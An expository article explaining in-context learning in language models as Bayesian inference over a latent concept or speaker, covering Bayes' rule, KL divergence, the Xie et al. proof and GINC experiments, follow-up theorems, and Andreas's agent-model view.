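# In-context learning as inference about who is speaking

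## Prediction, mixtures and Bayes' rule

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to pick up a task or pattern from the text in its input, without any change to its parameters. It has several competing explanations. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists interpretations in terms of gradient descent, linear regression, meta-learning and Bayesian inference. The Bayesian interpretation starts from the fact that every text has a source, such as a topic, a task or a writer, which the text may not name. The words so far are evidence about that source, and a good prediction of the next word uses that evidence. If the source is a person, real or invented, predicting the text partly means working out who is speaking.

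A language model is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) given the tokens before it (Andreas, *Language Models as Agent Models*, 2022). A program writes by drawing a token from that distribution, appending it to the text and repeating. Long before neural language models, Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it, and used their results to estimate how much information a letter of English carries (*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*).

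Training adjusts the model's parameters (weights) so that it gives more probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. The usual penalty for each token is −log p(token | preceding tokens), and training lowers the sum of these penalties over a large body of text. On average, the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually follows each context. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that the sum is also the length of a compressed code for the text, which encodes each item using a predictor fitted to everything before it. Early items need longer codes because the predictor has seen little. A model that adapts quickly to the document at hand therefore has a lower total penalty, so next-token training rewards fast adaptation even though nobody set that as a goal.

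For most of its training documents, a language model isn't told who the writer is, much like a reader trying to guess the next sentence of an unsigned letter. Grammar and general knowledge help, but the reader would guess better knowing that the writer was a retired sea captain or a ten-year-old at summer camp. The reader can recover part of that advantage from clues in the letter. Andreas argues that when the writers in a collection differ in what they believe, a reliable model has to infer the likely author of the opening in order to continue it consistently.

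### In-context learning

The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The paper compared two ways of getting a model to do a task. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. The "few-shot" method puts examples, usually 10 to 100, in the input before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

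*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. When the input is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", each on its own line, GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". "Marie Curie was" alone could continue in many ways, such as with "born" or "a physicist", but the two lines above it make a nationality the likely continuation.

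Researchers were puzzled because machine learning systems ordinarily learn from examples by changing their parameters, but this model's parameters were the same before and after the two lines. A post by the Stanford AI Lab points out another oddity. Earlier systems that learned from examples in their input had been trained to do so, whereas GPT-3 had only been trained to predict text. The prompt also doesn't look like ordinary text, since a biography that gives Einstein's nationality usually goes on to his occupation, and hardly ever to Gandhi.

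Part of the puzzle goes away once we separate the weights from the activations, which are the temporary numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Elmoznino and colleagues describe the fixed weights as a learning procedure and the activations as the predictor that this procedure has fitted to the present context. The same weights therefore produce different activations, and so different predictions, in different contexts. This explains where the learning happens but not what the procedure is. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it encountered in training. Xie and colleagues argued for recognition and proved, for a simplified kind of training text, that examples can be enough to identify the right task.

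### Mixtures and the posterior predictive

The recognition account uses a few terms from probability. Suppose Nora, who gardens, writes three quarters of the letters from one house, and her brother Tom, who skis, writes the rest. Picking one of these letters at random is sampling from a *mixture*, a distribution that first draws a component (here a writer) with some weight and then draws a text from that component. The writer is a *latent* variable because it shapes the text but doesn't appear in it. The weights before anyone reads a word, 0.75 for Nora and 0.25 for Tom, are the *prior*. The *support* of the mixture is the set of components with non-zero weight.

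Now the letter begins, "The first frost came last night, and I was". Suppose one in a thousand of Nora's letters opens like this, and six in a thousand of Tom's. These figures are the *likelihoods*: the probability of the context given each writer. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

p(s | context) = p(context | s) p(s) / Σ_s′ p(context | s′) p(s′)

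The result is the *posterior*, the weight on each writer after reading. Suppose also that Nora would continue with "delighted" 2% of the time and Tom 20%.

| Writer | Prior | Likelihood of the opening | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of "delighted" next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.00075 | 1/3 | 0.02 |
| Tom | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.00150 | 2/3 | 0.20 |

A reader who averages the two writers' predictions, each with its posterior weight, gives "delighted" a probability of 1/3 × 0.02 + 2/3 × 0.20 = 0.14. With the prior weights the figure would have been 0.065. A reader who decided outright that Tom was the writer would say 0.20, and would be overconfident. The average is the *posterior predictive*, and in general it reads:

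p(next | context) = Σ_s p(next | s, context) p(s | context)

When the latent variable is continuous, an integral replaces the sum, as Xie and colleagues write it. The context appears in both factors on the right. It shifts the weights on the writers and affects the prediction for each writer, since Tom's next word depends on the sentence he has begun as well as on who he is. A component outside the support has a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero however much text there is.

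The identity holds for any mixture. The joint probability of a next token and a writer s, given the context, is p(next | s, context) p(s | context), and summing over every possible s gives p(next | context). Nothing in this proof requires s to be a writer. If s recorded whether the finished letter has an even number of words, the equation would still hold, without explaining anything about letters. The statement that in-context learning "is" Bayesian inference therefore has content only when its proponent says what s stands for, and shows that documents in the training text differ in that respect and that the difference affects how they continue.

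A network could output 0.14 for "delighted" by weighing up two writers internally, or by some shortcut that happens to give the same number. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) builds this distinction into its definitions. It calls the rule behind a set of examples a concept c, and separates predicting the answer to a new question from recovering c, so success at the first does not automatically count as success at the second. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the related point that in-context learning, as usually defined, works directly with the posterior predictive and offers no separate control for the prior. The final probabilities show only the average, which many combinations of priors and likelihoods could have produced.

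A model's outputs alone can still show that the hypothesis is false. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* examines one consequence of Bayesian inference, the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian reader's current forecast must equal the average forecast it expects to make after one more observation. If a model's forecasts drift in a predictable direction as it reads its own samples, it is not doing Bayesian inference on that data, whatever s might be.

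### Log odds and KL divergence

Products of many small likelihoods are awkward, and comparisons between two candidates are easier on a logarithmic scale. The *odds* of a against b are the ratio of their weights, and the *log odds* are the logarithm of that ratio. Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

log [p(a | context) / p(b | context)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + log [p(context | a) / p(context | b)]

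The posterior log odds are the prior log odds plus the log-likelihood ratio. In natural logarithms, the prior log odds on Tom against Nora are log(1/3) = −1.10. The opening of the letter adds log 6 = 1.79, which raises them to 0.69, or odds of two to one. If the next word is "delighted", it adds log 10 = 2.30, and the odds on Tom rise to twenty to one. Each further token adds the log of the ratio of the probability Tom would have given it at that point in the letter to the probability Nora would have given it.

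The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−L), converts log odds L back to a probability. Its graph is S-shaped, so evidence that arrives in equal steps on the log scale moves the probability slowly at first, quickly around one half, and then slowly again. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) apply this decomposition to personas in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, with a target persona as one candidate and everything that does not fit it as the other.

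How large is a typical step? *Reference posterior distributions*, a section of a statistics textbook, explains that one can treat the log-likelihood ratio as the information an observation provides for telling two hypotheses apart, and that Kullback and Leibler took its mean in 1951. Their quantity, the *KL divergence*, is the average log-likelihood advantage of the true distribution P over another distribution Q, where the average runs over observations x that P produces:

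KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four. Each head changes the log odds that it is biased by log(0.75/0.5) = 0.41, and each tail changes them by log(0.25/0.5) = −0.69. If the coin is biased, the average gain per toss is 0.75 × 0.41 − 0.25 × 0.69, or about 0.13, which is the KL divergence of the biased coin from the fair one. If only one coin in a hundred is biased, the prior log odds are log(1/99) = −4.6. Ten tosses with eight heads multiply the odds by 6.4, which raises the probability of bias to only 6%. At 0.13 per toss, the log odds take about 35 tosses on average to reach zero, which is even odds. The divergence is not symmetric, so if the coin is fair, the evidence for fairness builds up at a different rate, 0.14 per toss.

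KL divergence also applies to training: a language model's average penalty exceeds the lowest achievable one by exactly the KL divergence between the true distribution of text and the model's own. The excess is zero only when the fit is perfect, and if the training text is a mixture, a perfectly fitted model outputs the posterior predictive of that mixture. Xie and colleagues assume such a fit for their proof. Real networks fit only approximately, and their average error can be small even if they make large errors on contexts that are rare in training. An odd prompt is likely to be one of those contexts.

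### Base models and chat models

So far "language model" has meant a *base model*, one trained only to predict text. Most people use *chat models*, which developers make by training a base model further to produce one side of a dialogue. This training uses demonstrations of good answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that score well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the character on that side of the dialogue *the Assistant* and distinguish it from the network that generates its text. A base model can play the Assistant too, if only roughly. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request, which conditions the model without changing its weights. Further training changes the weights and also what the output probabilities mean. *Predicting vs.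 Acting* (2024) found that models trained with human feedback put nearly all of the next-token probability on a single token, more than base models did, and that this concentration was especially strong when they continued text they had generated. Such probabilities are no longer simple estimates of how often human writers continue a text in a given way, so a result about base models can't be applied to chat models without further argument.

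If a chat model infers its own character from the text so far, then a user's insistence, a run of bad examples and the Assistant's own earlier lapses are all evidence about who the Assistant is. Enough of this evidence could change the Assistant's behavior without any change to the model's weights. If training has fixed the character instead, the Assistant can learn only about its situation from the text, and a developer who wants a different character has to train for it.

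## The latent document concept and the proof that examples reveal it

Xie and colleagues made the recognition account precise by proving it for artificial documents simple enough to analyse exactly. Every document in their model has a *latent concept*, an unobserved variable that takes one value for the whole document and fixes the probabilities of its tokens. In a collection of encyclopedia biographies, the concept might be the pattern of giving a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A good predictor infers that pattern within a few sentences and uses it for the rest of the page. The theorem gives conditions under which such a predictor can identify the concept behind a list of worked examples, even though ordinary documents rarely look like such a list.

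### Documents and prompts

A *hidden Markov model* moves through a series of unobserved states and emits one token from each. The next state depends only on the current one, through a table of transition probabilities, and each token depends only on the state that emits it. In the biographies, the states could be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the tokens "Einstein", "German" and "physicist". Someone who sees only the tokens has to infer the states, and earlier tokens can help, so the best prediction of the next token may depend on text a long way back.

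The concept θ is the transition table. To write a document, the model draws θ from a prior p(θ) and then runs the hidden Markov model with that table for T tokens:

p(o_1, …, o_T) = ∫ p(o_1, …, o_T | θ) p(θ) dθ

This is the same kind of mixture as the letters from Nora and Tom's house, with transition tables in place of writers. A document now has two levels of hidden variables, a concept that stays the same throughout and a hidden state that changes with every token.

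Prompts come from a different process. It starts from one *prompt concept*, θ*, and builds each example separately. It draws a first hidden state from a special start distribution, p_prompt, and then follows the transition table θ* until the example has k tokens. The first k − 1 tokens are the input x and the last is the output y. A delimiter, such as a newline, follows each example. After n examples comes a test input with no output:

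x_1, y_1, delimiter, x_2, y_2, delimiter, …, x_n, y_n, delimiter, x_test

Within each example, the tokens follow θ* as they would in a document, but the jumps between examples, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", do not. The pretraining mixture gives these jumps a low probability, and each further example adds another, so the whole prompt is very improbable.

This makes the problem harder than ordinary Bayesian inference. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that a posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameter value as observations accumulate, but it typically assumes that the observations are independent or come from the distribution that the model describes. Xie and colleagues needed a new proof because the examples are independent under the process that made the prompt but dependent under the pretraining distribution, which treats the whole prompt as one continuous document.

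Their predictor chooses the answer that is most probable under the pretraining distribution p, given the prompt:

f_n(x_test) = argmax_y p(y | S_n, x_test)

where S_n stands for the n examples with their delimiters. There is no neural network in this formula, because Xie and colleagues assume a perfect fit to p. They measure success by the share of test inputs for which the top answer is wrong.

### The five assumptions

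Two assumptions concern the delimiter, such as a newline. The first is that some hidden states always emit it and no other state ever does. A newline therefore shows that the process is in a delimiter state, but not which one. The second assumption limits how much evidence a newline can give about the concept. Under θ*, every state moves to a delimiter state with a probability above some constant c_1. Under every other concept, this probability stays below a constant c_2. The probability that a document begins in a delimiter state lies between c_3 and c_4. To see why the limit matters, suppose that one concept is the layout of poems, and that poems use newlines ten times as often as any other kind of document. Every newline in a prompt would then add log 10 to the log odds of poetry, whatever the examples were about.

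The third assumption limits the shift at the start of an example. It compares p_prompt with the pretraining distribution, under θ*, of the hidden state that follows a delimiter. The probabilities that these two distributions give to any event must differ by less than Δ/4, where Δ is the gap in probability between the best answer and the second best. The shift can therefore be larger for a question with a clear answer than for one with two almost equally likely answers.

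The fourth assumption is that θ* belongs to the family of concepts that generated the pretraining documents. The fifth is a set of regularity conditions, which mostly rule out zero probabilities. Under θ*, any state can follow any other with a probability above c_5, any state can begin a document with a probability of at least c_8, and every token can come from some state with a probability above c_6. The prior covers the whole family and is bounded. Without these conditions, the true concept might give the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" a probability of exactly zero, and one such jump would permanently eliminate that concept. How far real writers meet these assumptions is covered below, in the discussion of pretraining text.

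### How the other concepts lose their weight

The proof starts from the posterior predictive and divides it by the prompt's likelihood under θ*. That likelihood is the same number for every possible answer, so the division doesn't affect which answer comes out on top:

p(y | S_n, x_test) ∝ ∫ p(y | S_n, x_test, θ) · [p(S_n, x_test | θ) / p(S_n, x_test | θ*)] · p(θ) dθ

The ratio in square brackets compares how well θ and θ* account for the prompt. It always equals 1 for θ*. If it goes to zero for every other concept, the predictor ends up using θ* alone.

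Xie and colleagues write the logarithm of this ratio as an average over examples:

r_n(θ) = (1/n) log [p(S_n, x_test | θ) / p(S_n, x_test | θ*)]

The ratio is then exp(n · r_n(θ)), so whether it shrinks or grows with more examples depends on the sign of r_n. If r_n settles at −0.5, the ratio is about 0.007 after ten examples and 0.00005 after twenty. If r_n settles at a positive number, the ratio grows exponentially and the wrong concept comes to dominate.

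To find the limit, the proof splits the prompt's likelihood into one factor per example. If the examples were independent under θ, the likelihood would simply be the product of the terms p(O_i | θ), where O_i is the i-th example. They aren't independent, because the hidden state carries information across the newline. But once the hidden state at the newline is given, nothing earlier in the prompt affects the next example. The predictor has to average over the possible delimiter states, and the bounds c_1 to c_4 limit how much this averaging can change the result. The product is therefore correct up to a bounded factor for each example. On the log scale, the error per example is at most

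ε_delim = 2(log c_2 − log c_1) + log c_4 − log c_3

The test input contributes one more bounded term, which disappears when we divide by n.

What remains is the average of log [p(O_i | θ) / p(O_i | θ*)] over the examples. As n grows, this tends to its expected value under the prompt process, which is a difference of two KL divergences:

KL(p_prompt ‖ p(· | θ*)) − KL(p_prompt ‖ p(· | θ))

The first divergence is small. Examples from the prompt differ from text under θ* only in how they start, which costs at most ε_start = log(1/c_8). The second is the evidence against θ, and it splits into a sum over the k tokens of an example. Write KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) for the average log-likelihood advantage of the prompt distribution over θ on the j-th token, given the tokens before it in the example. Putting the pieces together gives

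lim r_n(θ) < −Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) + ε_start + ε_delim

The right-hand side is negative when the summed divergences exceed the two errors. Xie and colleagues call θ* *distinguishable* if this holds for every other concept in the family:

Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim for all θ ≠ θ*

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let c_1 = 0.05, c_2 = 0.10, c_3 = 0.01, c_4 = 0.02 and c_8 = 0.01. Then ε_delim is 3 log 2, or 2.08, and ε_start is log 100, or 4.61, for a total of about 6.7. Suppose the advantage over some other concept averages 0.9 per token. A seven-token example gives 6.3, which is too little. An eight-token example gives 7.2, which exceeds the total by about 0.5, so in the long run each new example divides the other concept's relative weight by at least 1.6 on average.

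In the seven-token case, a longer list of examples wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the errors recur with every example and would grow at the same rate as the evidence. Longer examples do help, because they add tokens that follow θ* without adding unnatural jumps. Most of these tokens are in the inputs. For example, the words "Albert Einstein was" favour biographies over recipes before any answer appears.

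One step is left. Even with all the weight on θ*, the predictor still expects the test input to start as text normally starts after a newline, whereas it really starts according to p_prompt. The third assumption ensures that this discrepancy moves the probability of each answer by less than Δ/2, which is too little for the second-best answer to overtake the best. This completes Theorem 1: if the five assumptions and distinguishability hold, then as n grows without limit,

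argmax_y p(y | S_n, x_test) → argmax_y p_prompt(y | x_test)

and the predictor's error falls to the lowest that any predictor could achieve. The theorem covers only the top answer. The other probabilities can remain somewhat off, and the theorem gives no number of examples that would be enough.

### Concepts that are too similar to separate

Distinguishability fails whenever the concepts form a continuum, because some transition tables will be arbitrarily close to θ*. Confusing θ* with a nearby concept shouldn't raise the error much, since the two predict nearly the same text. Theorems 2 and 3 formalize this by bounding the excess error, which is the error above the lowest achievable.

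If a concept fails the condition, its k divergences add up to no more than ε_start + ε_delim. The average per token is therefore small when examples are long. The difficulty is that the task depends only on the last token, and the whole difference between two concepts could lie there. Theorem 2 excludes this with a smoothness assumption. Near θ*, the divergence at each position must grow as the square of the distance between the concepts, at a rate given by the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the predictions change as the concept changes. Let γ be the largest such rate, over all positions and directions, divided by the smallest. Then

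excess error ≤ g⁻¹( O( γ · sup(ε_start + ε_delim) / (k − 1) ) )

where "sup" takes the worst case among the concepts that fail the condition, and g is a function that converts divergences into rates of wrong answers. Theorem 3 does without smoothness. It gives the test input a random length between 2 and k, so that the error becomes an average over positions, and γ drops out of the bound. In exchange, the test inputs now vary in length while the examples in the prompt don't. Xie and colleagues left that mismatch to later work.

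The paper treats g⁻¹ as roughly linear and concludes that the excess error falls roughly as 1/k. This slightly overstates how fast the guarantee improves for long examples. The function g(δ) = ½[(1 − δ) log(1 − δ) + (1 + δ) log(1 + δ)] is close to δ²/2 when δ is small. The guarantee then shrinks as 1/√k, so halving it takes examples four times as long.

The paper also briefly checks how example length affects GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage. With five short examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 69.8% right. With five examples about twice as long, it got 70.7%, even though the test passages were all short. Repeating the five short examples to make the prompt longer gave 69.6%, and using ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are all under two points and the paper gives no error bars for them.

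### The GINC experiments

To test the theory on trained networks, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset called GINC. Each hidden state pairs an entity (such as Einstein) with a property (such as nationality), and a ten-by-ten table assigns a token to each pair. The concept is the transition table for properties. Entities follow a table common to all concepts, and at each step the entity stays the same with probability at least 0.9, as in a text that stays on one subject. The pretraining set had 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens, and mixed 5 concepts in equal proportions. Test prompts had 0 to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. The correct answer was always the most probable one under the prompt's concept, so a perfect predictor could score 100%.

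The researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Both became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. The theory predicts these two results most directly, the first from Theorem 1 and the second from distinguishability and the bounds in k. They held even though the prompts may have broken the third assumption, because every example in a prompt began with the same randomly chosen property, which doesn't match what follows a delimiter in the pretraining distribution. The assumptions are therefore sufficient for in-context learning but may be stricter than necessary.

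Three further experiments removed parts of the structure. In the first, the pretraining data contained only one concept, and accuracy stayed flat as examples were added. The mixture account explains this, since a prior with all its weight on one concept leaves the examples nothing to shift. Such a model can still use its context to infer the current hidden state, as *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) points out for a single hidden Markov model. In the second, the pretraining data had random transitions, so the network saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no concepts, and in-context learning failed again. Theorem 1 doesn't imply this failure, because it shows only that a mixture is sufficient for in-context learning, not that it is necessary. The experiment is therefore separate evidence that the mixture matters, at least in GINC.

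In the third experiment, the prompts came from five new concepts that were absent from pretraining, and in-context learning failed here too. The theorem doesn't cover this case because its fourth assumption doesn't hold. Bayes' rule still gives a prediction, which is that the new concepts have zero prior probability, so all the weight goes to whichever familiar concepts fit the prompt least badly. A network might have done better by learning something more general than its five training concepts. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the two possibilities as ideal predictors, a memorising one whose prior is over the tasks in its training mixture and a generalising one whose prior is over the wider distribution those tasks came from. The GINC networks behaved like the memorising predictor. Later work, such as *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task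 Inference in Transformers* (2026), looks for a posterior inside a network by comparing the exact posterior with the network's internal states.

The theory does not cover the effects of model size and architecture. The table gives results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples of 10 tokens each.

| Network | Parameters | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
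| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

The 12-layer and 16-layer transformers predict new documents equally well, yet the larger one is more accurate on prompts. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that size helps in-context learning beyond its effect on the loss. But the accuracy intervals overlap, and with a vocabulary of 150 both models scored about 98%. The LSTM is better evidence that accuracy depends on more than the loss, because its loss is slightly worse than that of the two larger transformers while its accuracy is more than ten points higher.

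Theorem 1 can't explain such differences, because it assumes a perfect fit and all perfectly fitted models make the same predictions. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proved that a nearly perfect fit doesn't guarantee the right answer. For the same mixture of hidden Markov models, any tolerance ε > 0 and every sufficiently long prompt, there is a distribution within ε of the mixture in KL divergence that gives the wrong top answer to that prompt. Long lists of examples are so rare that even large errors on them hardly affect the average. The result shows only that such failures are possible. In practice, trained networks do learn from examples, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to the biases of the architecture and the training procedure.

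They also showed the problem in a simpler language, in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. After training a transformer on it, they gave the network openings that break the pattern, such as "abaa". It completed 43.7% of them so that the numbers of a's and b's matched. Two other networks, trained further on helpful or misleading completions, reached the same test loss but differed widely on these openings.

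The LSTM may outperform the transformer because of its architecture. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models, since both update a state one token at a time. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) cites later evidence that transformers may learn some hidden Markov models less well than recurrent networks do.

The theorem also doesn't predict that the order of the examples matters. The researchers drew ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each set on the 4-layer transformer. Accuracy differed by 10–40% between orders of the same set, much as it does in GPT-3. In the proof, the evidence about the concept is approximately a product with one factor per example, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023)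 lists order sensitivity among the facts that existing explanations, including the Bayesian one, don't cover.

Exact inference can depend on the order of the examples, though. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, note that the ideal predictor ignores order when the examples are independent given the task, but may depend on it when one example affects the next. Under the pretraining distribution, the examples in a GINC prompt do affect each other, because entities tend to persist even across a delimiter. A predictor that treats the prompt as a continuous document will therefore assign more probability to the test input being about the same entity as the last example. Some of the variation could come from this pattern, which holds in documents but not in prompts. The reported accuracies don't separate this effect from ordinary errors by the network.

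In one variant of GINC, with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, the model was less accurate with a few examples than with none, and accuracy recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural format initially distracts the model. Their theorem describes only the limit of many examples, so it allows for this drop but doesn't predict it.

### Beyond hidden Markov models

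The proof needs the hidden Markov model mainly to control what carries over from one example to the next. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) replaces it with an assumption: under each concept, the texts on either side of a newline are approximately independent. A concept can then be any distribution over strings, provided that it gives every token at least some minimum probability in every context and that its prior isn't too small. The result also applies to a finite number of examples. As examples accumulate, the ratio of the prompt's likelihood under a wrong concept to its likelihood under the right one shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the smallest KL divergence between the right concept and any other. As in the original theorem, this divergence has to exceed a threshold that accounts for the unnatural joins between examples.

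Wies and colleagues also allow for imperfect training, but they require the model's next-token probabilities to be within a small error of the true ones after every possible context. This excludes the counterexamples of Reizinger and colleagues, which are accurate on average but badly wrong on long prompts. However, training on documents only controls the average error. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, call the requirement unrealistic because it assumes closeness to the true distribution after any token sequence.

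Surprisingly, the prompt still identifies the concept when the labels in its examples are flipped at random, because the inputs carry enough evidence. Wies and colleagues connect this with experiments in which random labels barely reduced the accuracy of language models. However, the theorem doesn't cover a choice between two tasks with identical inputs, such as judging whether a film review is positive and judging whether it is well written. Such tasks differ only in the final token, and one token can't supply a divergence above the threshold.

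Zhang and colleagues give a different kind of guarantee, which doesn't depend on telling concepts apart. They describe in-context learning as *Bayesian model averaging*, which is another name for using the posterior predictive, and prove it for a broad class of models that includes the hidden Markov case. Their bound rests on a simple fact. A mixture gives any data at least the probability that one component z gives it, multiplied by the prior on z. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of examples t yields

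average log loss of the mixture ≤ average log loss of concept z + (1/t) log(1/p(z))

If the best concept has a prior of one in a thousand, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that concept's by at most 6.9 nats, or 0.35 per example over twenty examples. The bound concerns only predictions, so it holds even if the posterior never settles on a single concept. The pretraining data in this model already consist of sequences of examples, so the problem that made the original proof difficult does not arise. Zhang and colleagues add that their identity holds for any architecture, which partly explains why LSTMs can learn in context.

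*A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the log-likelihood-ratio argument to prompts that contain relevant text besides the examples. The ratio for the prompt then has one factor for the added text and one for the examples, and their product again goes to zero for every wrong concept.

Han and colleagues object that direct inference in a hidden Markov model takes a chain of matrix multiplications that grows with the number of examples, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They prove that, for the same kind of mixture, the Bayesian prediction approaches a weighted vote among the example outputs, up to a residual error that depends on how far the task's text differs from pretraining text as a whole. Examples whose inputs resemble the test input get more weight. A single attention layer, the part of a transformer that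 combines information from earlier positions, can compute a vote of roughly this form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such arrangements "amortized" because training does the heavy computation once, and the network afterwards approximates the answers that Bayes' rule would give under whatever assumptions the pretraining mixture contains.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) derives mixtures from a symmetry instead of assuming them. If the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its tokens, classical theorems show that the sequence is a mixture of independent draws from a randomly chosen distribution. If the probability depends only on how often each token follows each short run of tokens, the sequence is a mixture of Markov chains. Natural language has neither symmetry exactly, so these models are still simplified, but they don't require assumptions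 about topics or tasks.

Wakayama and Suzuki also account for the amount of pretraining data, for a mixture of several families of numerical regression tasks. They split the expected squared error into two parts. The first is the gap between the trained network and the ideal Bayesian predictor, which shrinks with more and longer pretraining prompts. The second is the uncertainty about the task that remains even with the ideal predictor. Uncertainty about which family the task belongs to disappears exponentially fast as examples arrive, leaving mostly the difficulty of the task itself. If the inputs at test time differ from those in pretraining, only the first part grows, in proportion to the size of the shift.

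The theorems above assume little about the prior except that it does not exclude the right concept. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study the prior's shape in a setting where each token may depend on all the tokens before it. They compare priors that concentrate on typical tasks with heavy-tailed priors, which give more weight to unusual ones. Heavy tails make it easier to select the right task from a prompt, especially when the prompt differs from the pretraining data. They also make it harder to learn the mixture well from a limited number of pretraining sequences, because unusual tasks are more varied and each appears rarely.

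## The speaker as the latent variable

In the theorems above, a latent concept can be almost any distribution over text. A writer has such a distribution too, since she is more likely to write some sentences than others. We can therefore replace the concept with a *speaker*. A speaker is whoever the text belongs to, real or fictional, and we treat the speaker as a latent variable with its own distribution over what they would say. Nora and Tom, the letter writers, were speakers in this sense.

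Treating the speaker as the latent variable requires three conditions. First, the speaker must stay the same throughout a document, because Xie and colleagues drew one concept for each document. A signed newspaper column meets this condition, but a forum thread needs a separate variable for each participant. Second, each speaker must assign a probability to every continuation, even on subjects this person has never written about, because the posterior predictive averages over all the speakers who still have some weight. Third, speakers must write differently, since two people whose writing has exactly the same distribution count as one speaker.

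### Beliefs, desires and what people write

Andreas makes two claims about language models. The first is that, while predicting the next word, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the context, and of other agents the text mentions. The second is that these representations affect the model's predictions, much as a person's state of mind affects what they say. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since a network could represent the writer's beliefs without that representation affecting its output.

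To say where such beliefs would come from, Andreas uses the belief-desire-intention model of the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D about how it should turn out. Together they lead to an intention I, and the intention leads to an action. If the action is meant to tell somebody something, it is an utterance U. For example, Ruth believes that the bakery closes at five and wants bread for supper. She forms the intention of getting her husband to stop there on his way home, and texts him, "Can you leave work early?" In symbols, a collection of text arises in three steps:

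(B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D)
I ~ p_intention(I | B, D)
U ~ p_utterance(U | I)

The training text contains only the utterances, so a language model learns a smoothed version of p(U) in which B, D and I are averaged out. But they still matter for prediction. Andreas imagines a model that has just written a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue plausibly, the model has to infer something about what else a person with that belief would believe, even though very few writers in the training text hold it.

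In this model the speaker is a pair (B, D). Andreas admits that it leaves a lot out, including emotion, text written without any particular intention, and automatically generated text. Real models also fail to keep the speaker consistent. In one of his samples from GPT-3, the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then two sentences later remembers her mother making it for her as a child.

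### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Its articles are lists of simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The three types are equally common. Each article has one author, who lists only propositions they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained an LSTM on them.

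Of the articles that the trained network wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. Andreas doesn't give the sizes of the two sets, but if they are equally large and don't overlap, and authors pick propositions at random, then half of the propositions in the encyclopedia come from each set. A network that had learned only these overall frequencies would write an article entirely from one set about once in 500 attempts. Andreas's network wrote such articles 64% of the time, and a perfect predictor would do so 67% of the time. The shortfall may come from occasional errors, because a single B-proposition in an otherwise A-type article makes it consistent only with an O-type author.

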